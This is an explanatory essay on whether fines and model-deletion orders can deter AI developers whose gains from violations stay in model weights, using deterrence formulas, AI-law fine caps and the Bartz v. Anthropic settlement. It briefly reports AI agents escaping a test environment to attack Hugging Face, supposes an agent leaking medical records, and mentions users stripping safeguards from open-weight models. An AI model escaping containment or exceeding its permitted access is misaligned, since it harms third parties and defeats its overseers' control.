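# Can liability deter AI developers when the benefit of a violation stays in the model weights?

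## What does a developer keep after breaking a rule to build a model?

Liability is legal responsibility for a violation or a harm. After a court or regulator establishes what a company did, the company pays compensation or a penalty, or obeys an order. Lawmakers want liability to compensate victims and to give companies that can foresee what they would have to pay a reason to follow the rules.

Deterring AI developers is difficult because a company that breaks a rule while building a model has the model afterward. Proceedings can take years, and in the meantime the company can sell access to the model and use it to build better ones and raise money. It still has the model when the penalty comes. Whether penalties can deter developers therefore depends first on what a company gains from a violation and which of those gains a court could take away.

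### Weights and training

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. The developer runs examples through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A network being trained to read handwritten digits may at first mistake a 7 for a 1, but after enough examples and corrections it gets most digits right, including ones that were not among the examples. Large language models are trained the same way on text, and the largest have hundreds of billions of weights.

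According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The Deletion Remedy*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) describes the weights as the primary asset that this spending buys, since anyone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the training. The weights are stored as a file, which can be copied at almost no cost.

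Deleting the training data does not change the file of model weights. The training algorithm used the data to adjust the weights, and the finished model runs without access to it. A developer could erase every book and photograph it collected, and the model would perform exactly as before. The legal scholar Tiffany Li, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, calls what remains an "algorithmic shadow" of the data. Models sometimes retain whole passages as well. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. If anything, this makes data deletion look weaker, since some of the data survives inside the model.

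### Three kinds of violation

The most familiar violation is training on data that the developer obtained or kept unlawfully. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company misled users about how much they could control this use of their photos, and let people who deactivated their accounts believe their photos had been deleted.

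A developer with lawful data can still skip a precaution that the law requires during training or testing. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight and without the safeguards it builds into its public products. In July 2026, AI agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The suit has only begun. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the state appears to single out one company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

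A rule can also forbid the model itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adopt "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable, in areas that include cyber offence and biological threats. The framework is voluntary, but a legislature could turn one of those lines into law by forbidding anyone to train a model that can carry out a certain class of cyberattack unaided. A developer that trained such a model would then break the law even if it had licensed its data and completed every test.

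A developer's gain from a violation is how much better off it is than if it had obeyed the rule, and this depends on the type of violation. A developer that used unlawful data could often have bought licences or collected other data, so its gain is the money and months it saved, plus any quality the lawful substitute would have lacked. A developer that skipped a test saves the cost of the test and avoids the delay, and its model may be identical to the lawful one. A forbidden capability has no lawful version, so everything the developer earns from it is gain.

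### Five forms of gain

Returning a stolen car repairs the owner's loss and removes the thief's gain, but model weights can't be returned in this way. The people in Everalbum's photographs never owned a face-recognition model, so giving them one would restore nothing, and the company could keep a copy. The nearest equivalent to returning the weights is destroying them, which works only if the developer deletes every copy, including backups and the intermediate versions saved during training.

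Destroying one model may also not be enough, because developers usually use it to make others. They train it further for particular uses, and they use its output as synthetic data to train other models. They can also pass on its abilities through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who used distillation to obtain highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. In principle, a developer can delete derived models and synthetic data as well, but someone has to trace them first, and with each generation it gets harder to tell what still derives from the violation.

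A developer keeps its knowledge of what works. Developers alternate between training and testing, and their staff learn which data help and which methods waste computing time. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small share of high-quality data. A developer that identified this share by training on material it had no right to use can license just that part for its next model. A court cannot make engineers forget what they learned. It can at most forbid the developer from using that knowledge, and it would then need a way to detect violations.

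A developer that reached the market early because it skipped a step also keeps the time it gained, even if it later deletes the source files. A court can respond by imposing a delay on the developer. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite *Integrated Cash Management Services v. Digital Transactions*, a 1990 US trade-secrets case in which the court accepted an injunction as a way to neutralise a head start, and they argue that the same logic fits AI. They do not estimate how long the lead from unlawful data typically is, and without an estimate a judge would have trouble choosing the length of the delay.

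The developer also keeps the customers and capital it won in the meantime, and these gains are partly recoverable. The developer can pay over its profits, but it is much harder to see how a judgment would send customers back to the rival they might have chosen, particularly once they have built products around the model. By then, the developer has also spent the investors' money on chips and salaries. Developers use customer feedback to improve their systems, so the gain from winning customers also feeds back into the weights.

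The retained gain is whatever the developer still has after paying every penalty and obeying every order. Judging by this list, it will rarely be zero. Even a complete and honest deletion of the weights and everything derived from them would not erase the knowledge or restore the lost months.

### Permanent gain and irreversible harm

A gain is permanent if the developer will keep it whatever a court does, and a harm is irreversible if nothing can restore its victims to their earlier position. Either can occur without the other. If a developer trains on news articles without a licence and reaches the market half a year early, that lead is permanent, but a payment might fully compensate the publishers. If an experimental agent escapes from its test environment and publishes patients' medical records, the developer gains nothing, but the harm is irreversible because nobody can make the records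 secret again.

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download can make both the harm and the developer's gain hard to reverse. Tse and colleagues describe such open-weight releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also says that published weights cannot be recalled, and adds that users can get round a published model's safeguards. Someone who removes the safeguards can share the altered model, and the original developer cannot see who is running it. If the weights carry a dangerous capability, the harm therefore cannot be undone. The developer's gain is about as hard to undo. Even if a court ordered the company to delete its own copy, the model would remain in circulation, and the company would keep the reputation and the community of users that the release brought in.

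Running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. An irreversible release is also not necessarily harmful. They discuss the benefits of openness at length, such as independent scrutiny and use by people who cannot send their data to an outside company.

### What a court can order, and what a rule can require first

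The ordinary remedy is compensatory damages, which aim to leave the victim no worse off than if the wrong had never happened, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages to punish and discourage it. A civil penalty goes to the state, often at a rate set by statute. In the OpenAI case, California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair-competition law by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

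Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up the profits of the wrong, regardless of how much the victim lost. Ongkaruck Sripetch, who ran fraudulent penny-stock schemes, challenged a disgorgement order, arguing that the government had not shown that any investor lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the government did not have to show this. It cited a case in which a man charged tourists to visit a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not enter the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but he received a third of the profits. When a wrongdoer has profited without making anyone poorer, the Court reasoned, a judge must either take away the gain or let the wrongdoer keep it, and the tradition behind such remedies favours taking it away.

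That reasoning looks promising for AI, since many people whose data goes into a model could not say how much money they lost as a result. But *Sripetch* was a securities case, and disgorgement in securities cases covers only net profits causally linked to the violation. A developer that spends more than it earns may have no net profit to surrender, even if it has a very valuable model. Utsunomiya and colleagues would address this by counting avoided costs, such as unpaid licence fees, as part of the gain.

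An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Before granting a permanent injunction, US courts ordinarily consider whether the plaintiff's injury is irreparable, whether money would be inadequate, how the hardships on each side compare, and what the public interest requires. Model deletion is an order to destroy models that a developer built with unlawful data or used unlawfully. The FTC introduced this remedy, also called algorithmic disgorgement, in 2019. Wilf-Townsend thinks the latter name is misleading, with some reason, because disgorgement takes the profit attributable to the wrong, while a deletion order can destroy a whole model to which the unlawful data contributed almost nothing.

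Besides civil penalties, California is seeking orders to end the alleged practices and the public nuisance, restitution of improperly obtained money or property, and surrender of profits, according to Xinhua. The list does not include destroying any model, though an order to end a nuisance can take many forms. The state could conceivably win on every count and the developer would still keep the weights.

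Liability applies after a violation, whereas an ex ante rule is a duty that a developer must meet before an activity starts, such as obtaining a licence, passing a test or showing proof of insurance. Liability is also meant to change what developers do beforehand, but it leaves them to judge how much care is worth taking, and it depends on someone later detecting and proving the fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that US courts would hold AI makers strictly liable, that is, responsible however careful they were. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still forming. Calo nonetheless expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Utsunomiya and colleagues favour an ex ante rule that would require developers to prove that their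 data is lawful before training begins, because nothing done afterwards undoes the copying.

People disagree about whether liability can deter a developer if the penalty leaves the gain in place. In 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, objected that the fine would not reverse the added value of the prediction algorithm that Google had trained on the data. On this view, such a penalty is only a price, and a developer will pay it whenever the model is worth more. Others can agree that it is a price and still expect it to deter if it is high enough. Wilf-Townsend, who favours deletion in suitable cases, grants that a fine could be so large that a company would rather delete its model than pay, but he sees no reason to think existing damages are close to that large. If such a penalty is achievable,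 nobody has to take the model away, because the developer would have done better to obey the rule.

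## Does a penalty have to take back the gain in order to deter?

Utsunomiya and colleagues think that it does, at least when a developer has trained a model on data it had no right to use. They object to a rule they call "delete if caught", which makes a developer delete the data once its violation comes to light. "Delete" here refers to the source files, and the developer keeps the model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

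- A developer will take data unlawfully if it expects the consequences to cost less than a licence.
- Deleting the source files after the model has shipped leaves the developer with the capability that the data helped to produce.
- If wrongdoers only have to return what they took, and only when someone catches them, many will take the chance.
- The remedy therefore has to reach the model itself, as the FTC's order against Everalbum did.

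The point about source files is hard to dispute, since a finished model runs without its training data. The rest of the argument is about incentives, and economists have a standard way of checking such arguments.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker (1968) proposed in *Crime and Punishment* that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Their motives may be the same as other people's, but their costs and benefits differ. If an offence brings in Y, and the offender has a probability p of a punishment equivalent to losing f, the expected income from the offence is Y − pf. An antitrust column from Competition Policy International (2016) points out that firms deciding whether to break a rule care only about the expected penalty, not whether a court will call it disgorgement or a fine.

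Adapting this to an AI developer takes four quantities. G is the developer's gain from the violation, and p is now the probability that a regulator or court detects the violation, proves it and carries out the penalty. F is the fine, and r is the share of the gain that the court recovers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

If nobody enforces the rule, the developer keeps G. If somebody does, the developer keeps G minus the recovered part, rG, and minus the fine. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives what the developer can expect to make from the violation:

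(1 − p)G + p(G − rG − F) = G − p(F + rG)

The penalty deters when this amount is below zero, which means that

p(F + rG) > G, or equivalently F > G(1/p − r).

This assumes the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a one-in-four chance of losing $4 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion.

With no fine, the condition becomes pr > 1, which is impossible because neither number can be larger than 1. Recovering the gain therefore never deters by itself. Even if enforcement is certain and takes back the whole gain, the developer breaks even and has no positive reason to obey. If the chance of enforcement is one in four, the developer keeps the gain three times out of four and otherwise ends up where it started, so it loses nothing by trying.

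If a violation gains the developer G and the probability of enforcement is p, the fine has to exceed G/p − G when the court can recover the whole gain, and G/p when it can recover none of it. A permanent gain therefore raises the necessary fine by G, whatever the probability of enforcement. The table shows how large the fine would have to be for a hypothetical gain of $4 billion.

| Probability of enforcement | Court recovers the whole gain | Court recovers half | Court recovers nothing |
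|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $36 billion | $38 billion | $40 billion |
| 0.25 | $12 billion | $14 billion | $16 billion |
| 0.50 | $4 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.90 | $0.44 billion | $2.44 billion | $4.44 billion |
| 1.00 | $0 | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The permanence of the gain matters most when enforcement is reliable. If the probability of enforcement is 0.25, the necessary fine rises from $12 billion to $16 billion when the gain can't be recovered, an increase of a third. At 0.9, it rises tenfold, from about $0.44 billion to $4.44 billion. In general, the fine grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of enforcement. When enforcement is rare, most of the fine has to make up for the times the developer gets away with the violation, so recovering the gain the few times it is caught adds little. When enforcement is reliable, recovering the gain provides nearly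 all the deterrence.

A legislature with a badly enforced rule might do better to improve enforcement than to look for a way to recover the gain. If the chance of enforcement is 0.25 and the gain can't be recovered, the necessary fine is $16 billion. Finding a way to recover the whole gain would cut it to $12 billion, while doubling the chance of enforcement would cut it to $8 billion, even with the developer keeping everything it gained. Detection costs money, however, and Becker noticed that the cheapest policy in theory is a tiny probability of an enormous fine. At a probability of 0.01, the fine would have to exceed $396 billion for a recoverable gain and $400 billion for a permanent one. Whether the gain was permanent would hardly matter, but it is hard to imagine a developer that could pay either fine.

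Statutes often fix the amount of the fine. A rule then deters only if the probability of enforcement exceeds G/(F + rG). With a gain of $4 billion and a fine of $6 billion, that threshold is 0.4 if the court can recover the whole gain and about 0.67 if it can recover none of it.

### What this does to "delete if caught"

Utsunomiya and colleagues are right that deleting the source files will not deter developers. The files are worth little once training is over, so r in the formula is close to 0, and a developer who faces no fine risks almost nothing.

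Their conclusion that the remedy must reach the model is harder to derive from these premises. Raising the fine by $4 billion deters as much as recovering a $4 billion gain. Their argument holds for the "manageable" penalty they have in mind, but the problem there is the size of the penalty. The same arithmetic applies to the remedy they prefer. If an order removed only the value of the violation from a model, the developer would still lose just its gain, and only if caught.

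Deleting a model can still deter without a fine, because it often takes more than the gain. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion and a version trained on lawful data would have been worth $16 billion. The gain is $4 billion, but a developer that loses the model early on loses $20 billion. At a 0.25 chance of enforcement, the expected loss is $5 billion, which exceeds the gain. Any loss beyond the gain works like a fine and belongs in F. Deletion therefore deters because it is out of proportion to the gain, which is also the main reason a court might hesitate to order it.

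### Penalties based on harm and penalties based on gain

A court can base a fine on the victims' losses or on the violator's gain, and the two can differ enormously. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compared them for acts that do more harm than they bring the injurer. If courts measure perfectly and always catch the injurer, either basis deters such acts, because paying back the gain leaves the injurer with no profit and paying for the harm leaves a loss.

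But courts make mistakes, and a penalty based on gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates the gain even slightly. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an act brings the injurer $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950. The injurer still comes out $50 ahead and so commits the act, whether the victim would lose $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm leaves much more room for error. If the harm is $200,000 and the court counts only half of it, the injurer still pays 100 times the gain.

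They also quantify the difference using a hypothetical population of a million people, each of whom could commit an act with a gain and a harm between $1 and $100. If people commit only the acts whose gain is at least as large as the harm, total gains exceed total harms by about $16.7 million. When courts misjudge both quantities by up to $1, harm-based penalties reduce that net benefit by less than 1%, while gain-based penalties reduce it by 32%. Even if courts misjudge the harm by up to $25 and the gain by no more than $1, the reduction is 4% with harm-based penalties and 35% with gain-based ones.

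These results assume that the court makes the injurer pay whenever it finds fault. Polinsky and Shavell add that gain-based penalties do even worse when harm, and therefore liability, is only a possibility, which is the same problem as pr > 1. If an act earns the injurer $100 and has a 50% chance of doing $500 of harm, the injurer expects to pay $50 when the penalty equals the gain and $250 when it equals the harm.

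The gain from training an AI model seems especially hard to estimate correctly, because a court has to work out what the developer would have earned with a lawful model that nobody built. A 5% underestimate of a $4 billion gain leaves the developer $200 million ahead even if enforcement is certain. Regulators also have to guess the probability of enforcement. If a regulator believes it catches half of all violations but catches only a quarter, it will set an $8 billion fine for the same $4 billion gain when it needed $16 billion.

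Sometimes the gain is easier to see than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of the money a factory saves by not installing pollution controls. The price of a safety test that a developer skipped is similarly easy to see, but the value of the months saved is not. Even then, they warn, basing the penalty on the gain could be a mistake. If the authority underestimates what the controls would have cost, the factory will pollute, however great the harm. They see more promise in charging the gain plus enough extra to cover a likely underestimate. Penalties are expensive to impose, largely because of legal fees, and they argue that this one would cost less to impose than a harm-based penalty as long as it was smaller than the harm. Wilf-Townsend sees model deletion as another way to avoid underestimating the gain, because a court that orders it may not have to price the gain. He adds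 that this works only if the model represents the value of the violation.

A harm-based fine must also be raised to account for violations that go unpunished. Becker notes that a fine should exceed the harm when conviction is uncertain, and he gives this as the intellectual justification for triple damages. The usual correction is to divide the harm by the probability of enforcement. Suppose the violation with a $4 billion gain does $1 billion of harm. At a probability of 0.25, the fine is $4 billion and the developer expects to pay $1 billion. At 0.9, the fine is about $1.11 billion and the expected payment is still $1 billion. In both cases the developer expects to make $3 billion after the fine, so it goes ahead.

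If the harm were $10 billion and the probability of being penalized were 0.25, the fine would be $40 billion. A developer facing that fine would obey the rule even though no court could recover any of the gain. If the developer can pay, deterrence under a properly corrected harm-based penalty therefore depends only on whether the harm is larger than the gain, not on whether the gain is permanent.

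### Is it a failure if the violation goes ahead?

On the efficiency view, the developer that expects to pay $1 billion and make $4 billion should go ahead. Becker measures the damage from an offence as the harm to others minus the gain to the offender, and here the gain exceeds the harm by $3 billion. He expected critics to call it immoral to sell permission to offend, and he replied that every punishment is a price. Six months in jail can be the price of stealing a car, and a fine is a price in a more convenient unit. Taking away the whole gain would stop the developer even though the violation did more good than harm. Polinsky and Shavell count this as a fault of gain-based penalties under strict liability.

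Much depends on what the $4 billion gain consists of. If the violation made a better model possible, or brought a useful one to the public sooner, the gain may add to what society has. But part of the gain from a head start is business that rivals would have won while obeying the rule. If rivals lost $3 billion this way, the total harm is $4 billion rather than $1 billion, which cancels the whole gain. A court that hears only from the people whose data the developer took will not normally count the rivals' loss. Saved licence fees also add nothing to what society has, because the people who would have received them lose as much as the developer saves.

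Others object to the pricing itself. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as money the state charges for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. According to a digest of the article, Cooter thought economists overlooked that some misbehaviour should be forbidden rather than priced. He also advised officials to set a price when they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of an activity is best. When they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm of each lapse, they should set a standard and sanction anyone who violates it.

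Under a sanction, the cost of an act jumps when it crosses the legal line. Even a slight violation brings the full penalty, which for most people is far more than they could gain, so they focus on where the line is, and a moderate change in the size of the penalty has little effect on what they do. A price has no such jump, and many people will respond to a small change in it. A legislature that relies on sanctions therefore does not need an accurate estimate of the gain, G, as long as the penalty is comfortably above G(1/p − r).

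The law professor Alex Raskolnikov later developed the distinction by asking which acts are always undesirable. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, explains the idea with theft and pollution. Theft moves money from one person to another and wastes effort, so no amount of it is good for society and the law can simply forbid it. Some polluting activities do more good than harm, and a flat ban would stop those too. De Geest adds that courts can require due care in such activities if they can tell good conduct from bad. If they can't, they can charge for the harm and let the actor decide whether to go ahead. If they can neither recognise the bad cases nor measure the harm, they have to permit everything or forbid everything, and will sometimes be wrong.

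On these criteria, AI violations fall into different categories. Training on unlicensed news articles looks like a candidate for a price, since licence fees give a rough measure of the harm and nobody knows the ideal amount of training on news. A publisher that would have refused at any fee will disagree. Skipping a required safety test is closer to crossing a line, because regulators can tell whether a developer ran the test but would struggle to measure the harm from one omission, particularly if nothing went wrong. If a legislature forbids a capability outright, it has decided that developers may not have it at any price, so deterrence has plainly failed if a developer pays the penalty and carries on.

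De Geest doubts that anyone can draw the line cleanly. Few acts are purely bad, and where the costs and benefits are hard to measure, lawmakers rely on their prior beliefs. He also expects people who profit from bad acts to switch to versions that look defensible. For example, instead of stealing $10 million from the company, a chief executive could receive it as a bonus under a formula that has little to do with performance. Similarly, a developer under a testing rule could run a weak test and describe it as adequate. A missing test is easy to recognise, but a court may take years to assess a weak one.

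### Deterring the violation and ending the use

Suppose the law sets the fine at $17 billion, enough to deter if the probability of paying it is 0.25, but a developer underestimates its chances of losing in court. It trains the model, loses and pays. The model still earns $1 billion a year more than it costs to run. Switching it off would give up that income and recover none of the fine, so the developer leaves it on. Wilf-Townsend argues against relying on damages, even damages high enough to deter, because a company will probably keep using the model if that use does not itself lead to a fine.

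Becker thought that the right fines would make it unnecessary to order companies to stop. His example was antitrust law, where firms facing fines equal to the harm would give up restraints of trade on their own, except any that were worth more to them than the fine. This works for a cartel because it keeps committing the offence for as long as it keeps prices up, so it can be fined again each month. Training ends once the weights exist. If the law forbids only training, the developer commits no further offence by running the model and can't be fined for it.

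Whether this matters depends on what harm the continued use causes. If a developer has compensated the publishers whose articles it used, and the model does them no further damage, there may be no reason to switch it off. Wilf-Townsend is more worried about privacy. A model can reveal personal details from its training data, and it can infer people's health, sexual orientation or political beliefs. Those inferences can harm people who were never in the training data, and who get nothing from a fine for how the developer collected it.

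A legislature could deal with continued use by charging the developer for the harm it does each year. A developer earning $1 billion a year from the use would pay the charge and continue if the harm were $300 million, but would stop if it were $1.5 billion. Such a charge is easier to set than a fine for the original violation. The court already knows the developer and the model, so enforcement is presumably much more likely, and the charge needs less scaling up to account for undetected violations. If the use is unacceptable at any price, a court can order the developer to stop or to delete the model.

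An order like that may do little to deter if it arrives after the developer has earned most of what the model would ever bring in. It can still prevent all the remaining harm, but it takes back only a small share of the gain. A regulator could therefore end the use of a model without deterring violations. It could also deter most developers and still have no power over one that went ahead.

### What the formula leaves out

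The formula treats the gain as a fixed number, but in a race the gain depends on what rivals do. Suppose breaking the rule is worth $4 billion to a developer if its rivals obey. If they break it and the first to finish takes most of the market, a developer that obeys loses the market, so breaking the rule might be worth $10 billion. With a 0.25 chance of enforcement and no recovery of the gain, the fine needed to deter is $16 billion in the first case and $40 billion in the second. A $20 billion fine would then deter a developer that expects its rivals to obey, but not one that expects them to break the rule.

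A larger fine can also lower the probability of enforcement, because it gives the developer a reason to spend more on avoiding it. With a fine of $16 billion, each percentage point that the developer takes off the probability is worth $160 million to it, which could justify a large legal budget. Becker makes a similar point about prison terms, observing that offenders with high earnings have more to lose from a conviction and so have a reason to spend more on planning, good lawyers and appeals.

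Managers make a company's decisions, so the formula ought to apply to them. An executive who owns 0.1% of the developer gets $4 million of a $4 billion gain and bears $16 million of a $16 billion fine. At a 0.25 chance of enforcement, the executive's expected share of the fine equals the gain, as it does for the company. But an executive who sells the shares after the model's release and before the judgment keeps the $4 million, and the buyers bear the $16 million loss. A bonus for an early launch has the same effect. A fine that is the right size for the company may therefore do little to deter the person who decides whether to wait for the safety test.

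Finally, a developer does not know the gain when it decides, so its attitude to risk matters. In Becker's analysis, raising the size of a punishment deters people who dislike risk more than raising its probability by the same percentage, and the reverse is true for people who like risk. If the founders of AI companies tend to like risk, which seems plausible, large and unlikely fines will deter them less than the formula predicts.

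Uncertainty also makes it awkward to base the penalty on the gain. Suppose a violation has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $40 billion and otherwise brings in nothing, so it is worth $4 billion on average. If the model fails, the court has no gain to take. Penalties on successful developers then have to provide all the deterrence, and with a 0.25 chance of enforcement, each would have to lose more than $160 billion. A fixed fine of just over $16 billion, imposed whether or not the model succeeded, would in theory deter equally well, but nine times out of ten it would fall on a developer whose violation had earned nothing to pay it with.

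## How do real penalties compare with the gains?

If a violation is worth $4 billion to a developer, no court can recover that gain, and the developer has a one-in-four chance of paying a fine, the fine has to exceed $16 billion to deter the violation. The largest sum ever recovered in a copyright suit is $1.5 billion, and the new laws written specifically for advanced AI mostly allow much less.

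### Fines under the AI laws

The European Union's AI Act allows the largest fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, or ignores certain other requests. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

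California's SB 53 has much lower limits. A large developer of frontier (the most advanced) models pays up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or departs from its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

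Both states initially proposed higher maximum penalties. California's lawmakers reduced theirs from $10 million while the bill was passing, according to a second analysis by the California Legislature. New York's reduced theirs from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run with $500 million in computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million.

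Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient test case for these limits because it disclosed its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. In 2025, it took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). A fine in 2026 would be based on 2025 revenue, so the EU maximum of 3% would be about $138 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $183 million a day.

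| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of 2025 compute spending | Time to take in that much, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fine in 2026 | $138 million | 3% | 1.9% | 18 hours |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.02% | 0.01% | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation, from 2027 | $3 million | 0.07% | 0.04% | 24 minutes |

The compute figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers, so it overstates what Anthropic spent on training. The EU maximum penalty is 28% of the cost of a single $500 million training run, and the California maximum is 0.2%.

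These comparisons make the EU fine look weaker than it is, because they use revenue, which overstates the gain from a violation. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size skips a safety test to release a model sooner. Mowshowitz puts the company's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%, or about $20 million a day. If waiting would cost a tenth of that, each day saved is worth $2 million. A fine of $138 million, if certain to be imposed, would then deter the developer from skipping any test that takes less than about 70 days. If the chance of paying is one in four, the limit falls to 17 days. California's $1 million penalty, even if certain, would deter the developer only from skipping tests that take less than half a day.

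The EU maximum, 3% of turnover, also grows with the company. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $33.1 billion through the third quarter, so a fine in 2027 could reach $993 million even if the company sold nothing in the fourth quarter. If the chance of paying it were one in four, a fine of that size would deter a developer from skipping a test that takes up to about four months. It would be far too small to deter the violation worth $4 billion. Deterring that would take a $16 billion fine at the same odds, and a 3% fine reaches that amount only if turnover is $533 billion.

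These comparisons use the maximum penalty, which a regulator may not impose. The total could also be higher, because a state can count several violations and a developer can face claims under other laws. The California and New York penalties are for failing to disclose information or follow promised safety practices, and they do not replace damages for harm. Still, California's penalty is small compared with the harm at stake. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty for one violation of the framework meant to manage such a risk is a thousandth of that $1 billion.

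### The settlement over pirated books

Copyright law has produced a much larger payment. In August 2024, authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Court documents showed that the company had taken more than 7 million books, partly to use as training data, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

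In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, a use that copyright law permits without a licence. He did not extend this ruling to the pirated copies, so Anthropic still faced a trial over how it had obtained them. The fair-use ruling still stands after the settlement, though it does not bind other courts, as Silicon Canals points out.

The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, and a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works. That is far fewer than 7 million because many of the files were duplicates or not books, and only works with a timely copyright registration counted. The $1.5 billion settlement comes to $3,109 per work. Lawyers' fees and costs reduce the fund,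 but owners claimed only 91.3% of the works, and the unclaimed money goes to those who did claim. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the result at about $3,127 per claimed work, which an author often has to split with a publisher. Three appeals filed in August, two by law firms over fees and one by a class member, could delay the payments.

Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two collections and any copies made from them, except those it must legally preserve, according to the National Law Review. It does not have to delete or change any model. One class member asked the court to order models deleted, and the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of either collection.

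If that statement is right, Bartz is not a clear example of a developer keeping an unlawful gain in its weights, because the released models were not trained on the pirated files. But the statement covers only commercial releases. The company could have trained internal models on the books and kept what its engineers learned, and the settlement would not affect that knowledge.

The payment covers only past copying. Lieff Cabraser, the authors' law firm, explains in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that it gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over what the models produce, and about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have brought their own suits.

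### Was $1.5 billion a lot?

US copyright law lets an owner claim statutory damages, a sum within a range fixed by law, without proving what the infringement cost. The range is $200 to $150,000 per work, though the usual minimum is $750 and the top of the range is for wilful infringement. For 482,460 works, damages would total $362 million at $750 each and $72.4 billion at $150,000 each. The settlement was about four times the usual minimum and 2% of the maximum.

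The size of the settlement relative to the company depends mostly on the date. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, just before it settled (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). Investors valued it at $183 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). By the time it filed its accounts, it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and its share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*).

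| Measure of Anthropic's size | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, July 2025 | $4 billion | 38% |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Valuation, December 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Cash and short-term investments, 2026 | $122 billion | 1.2% |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.1% |

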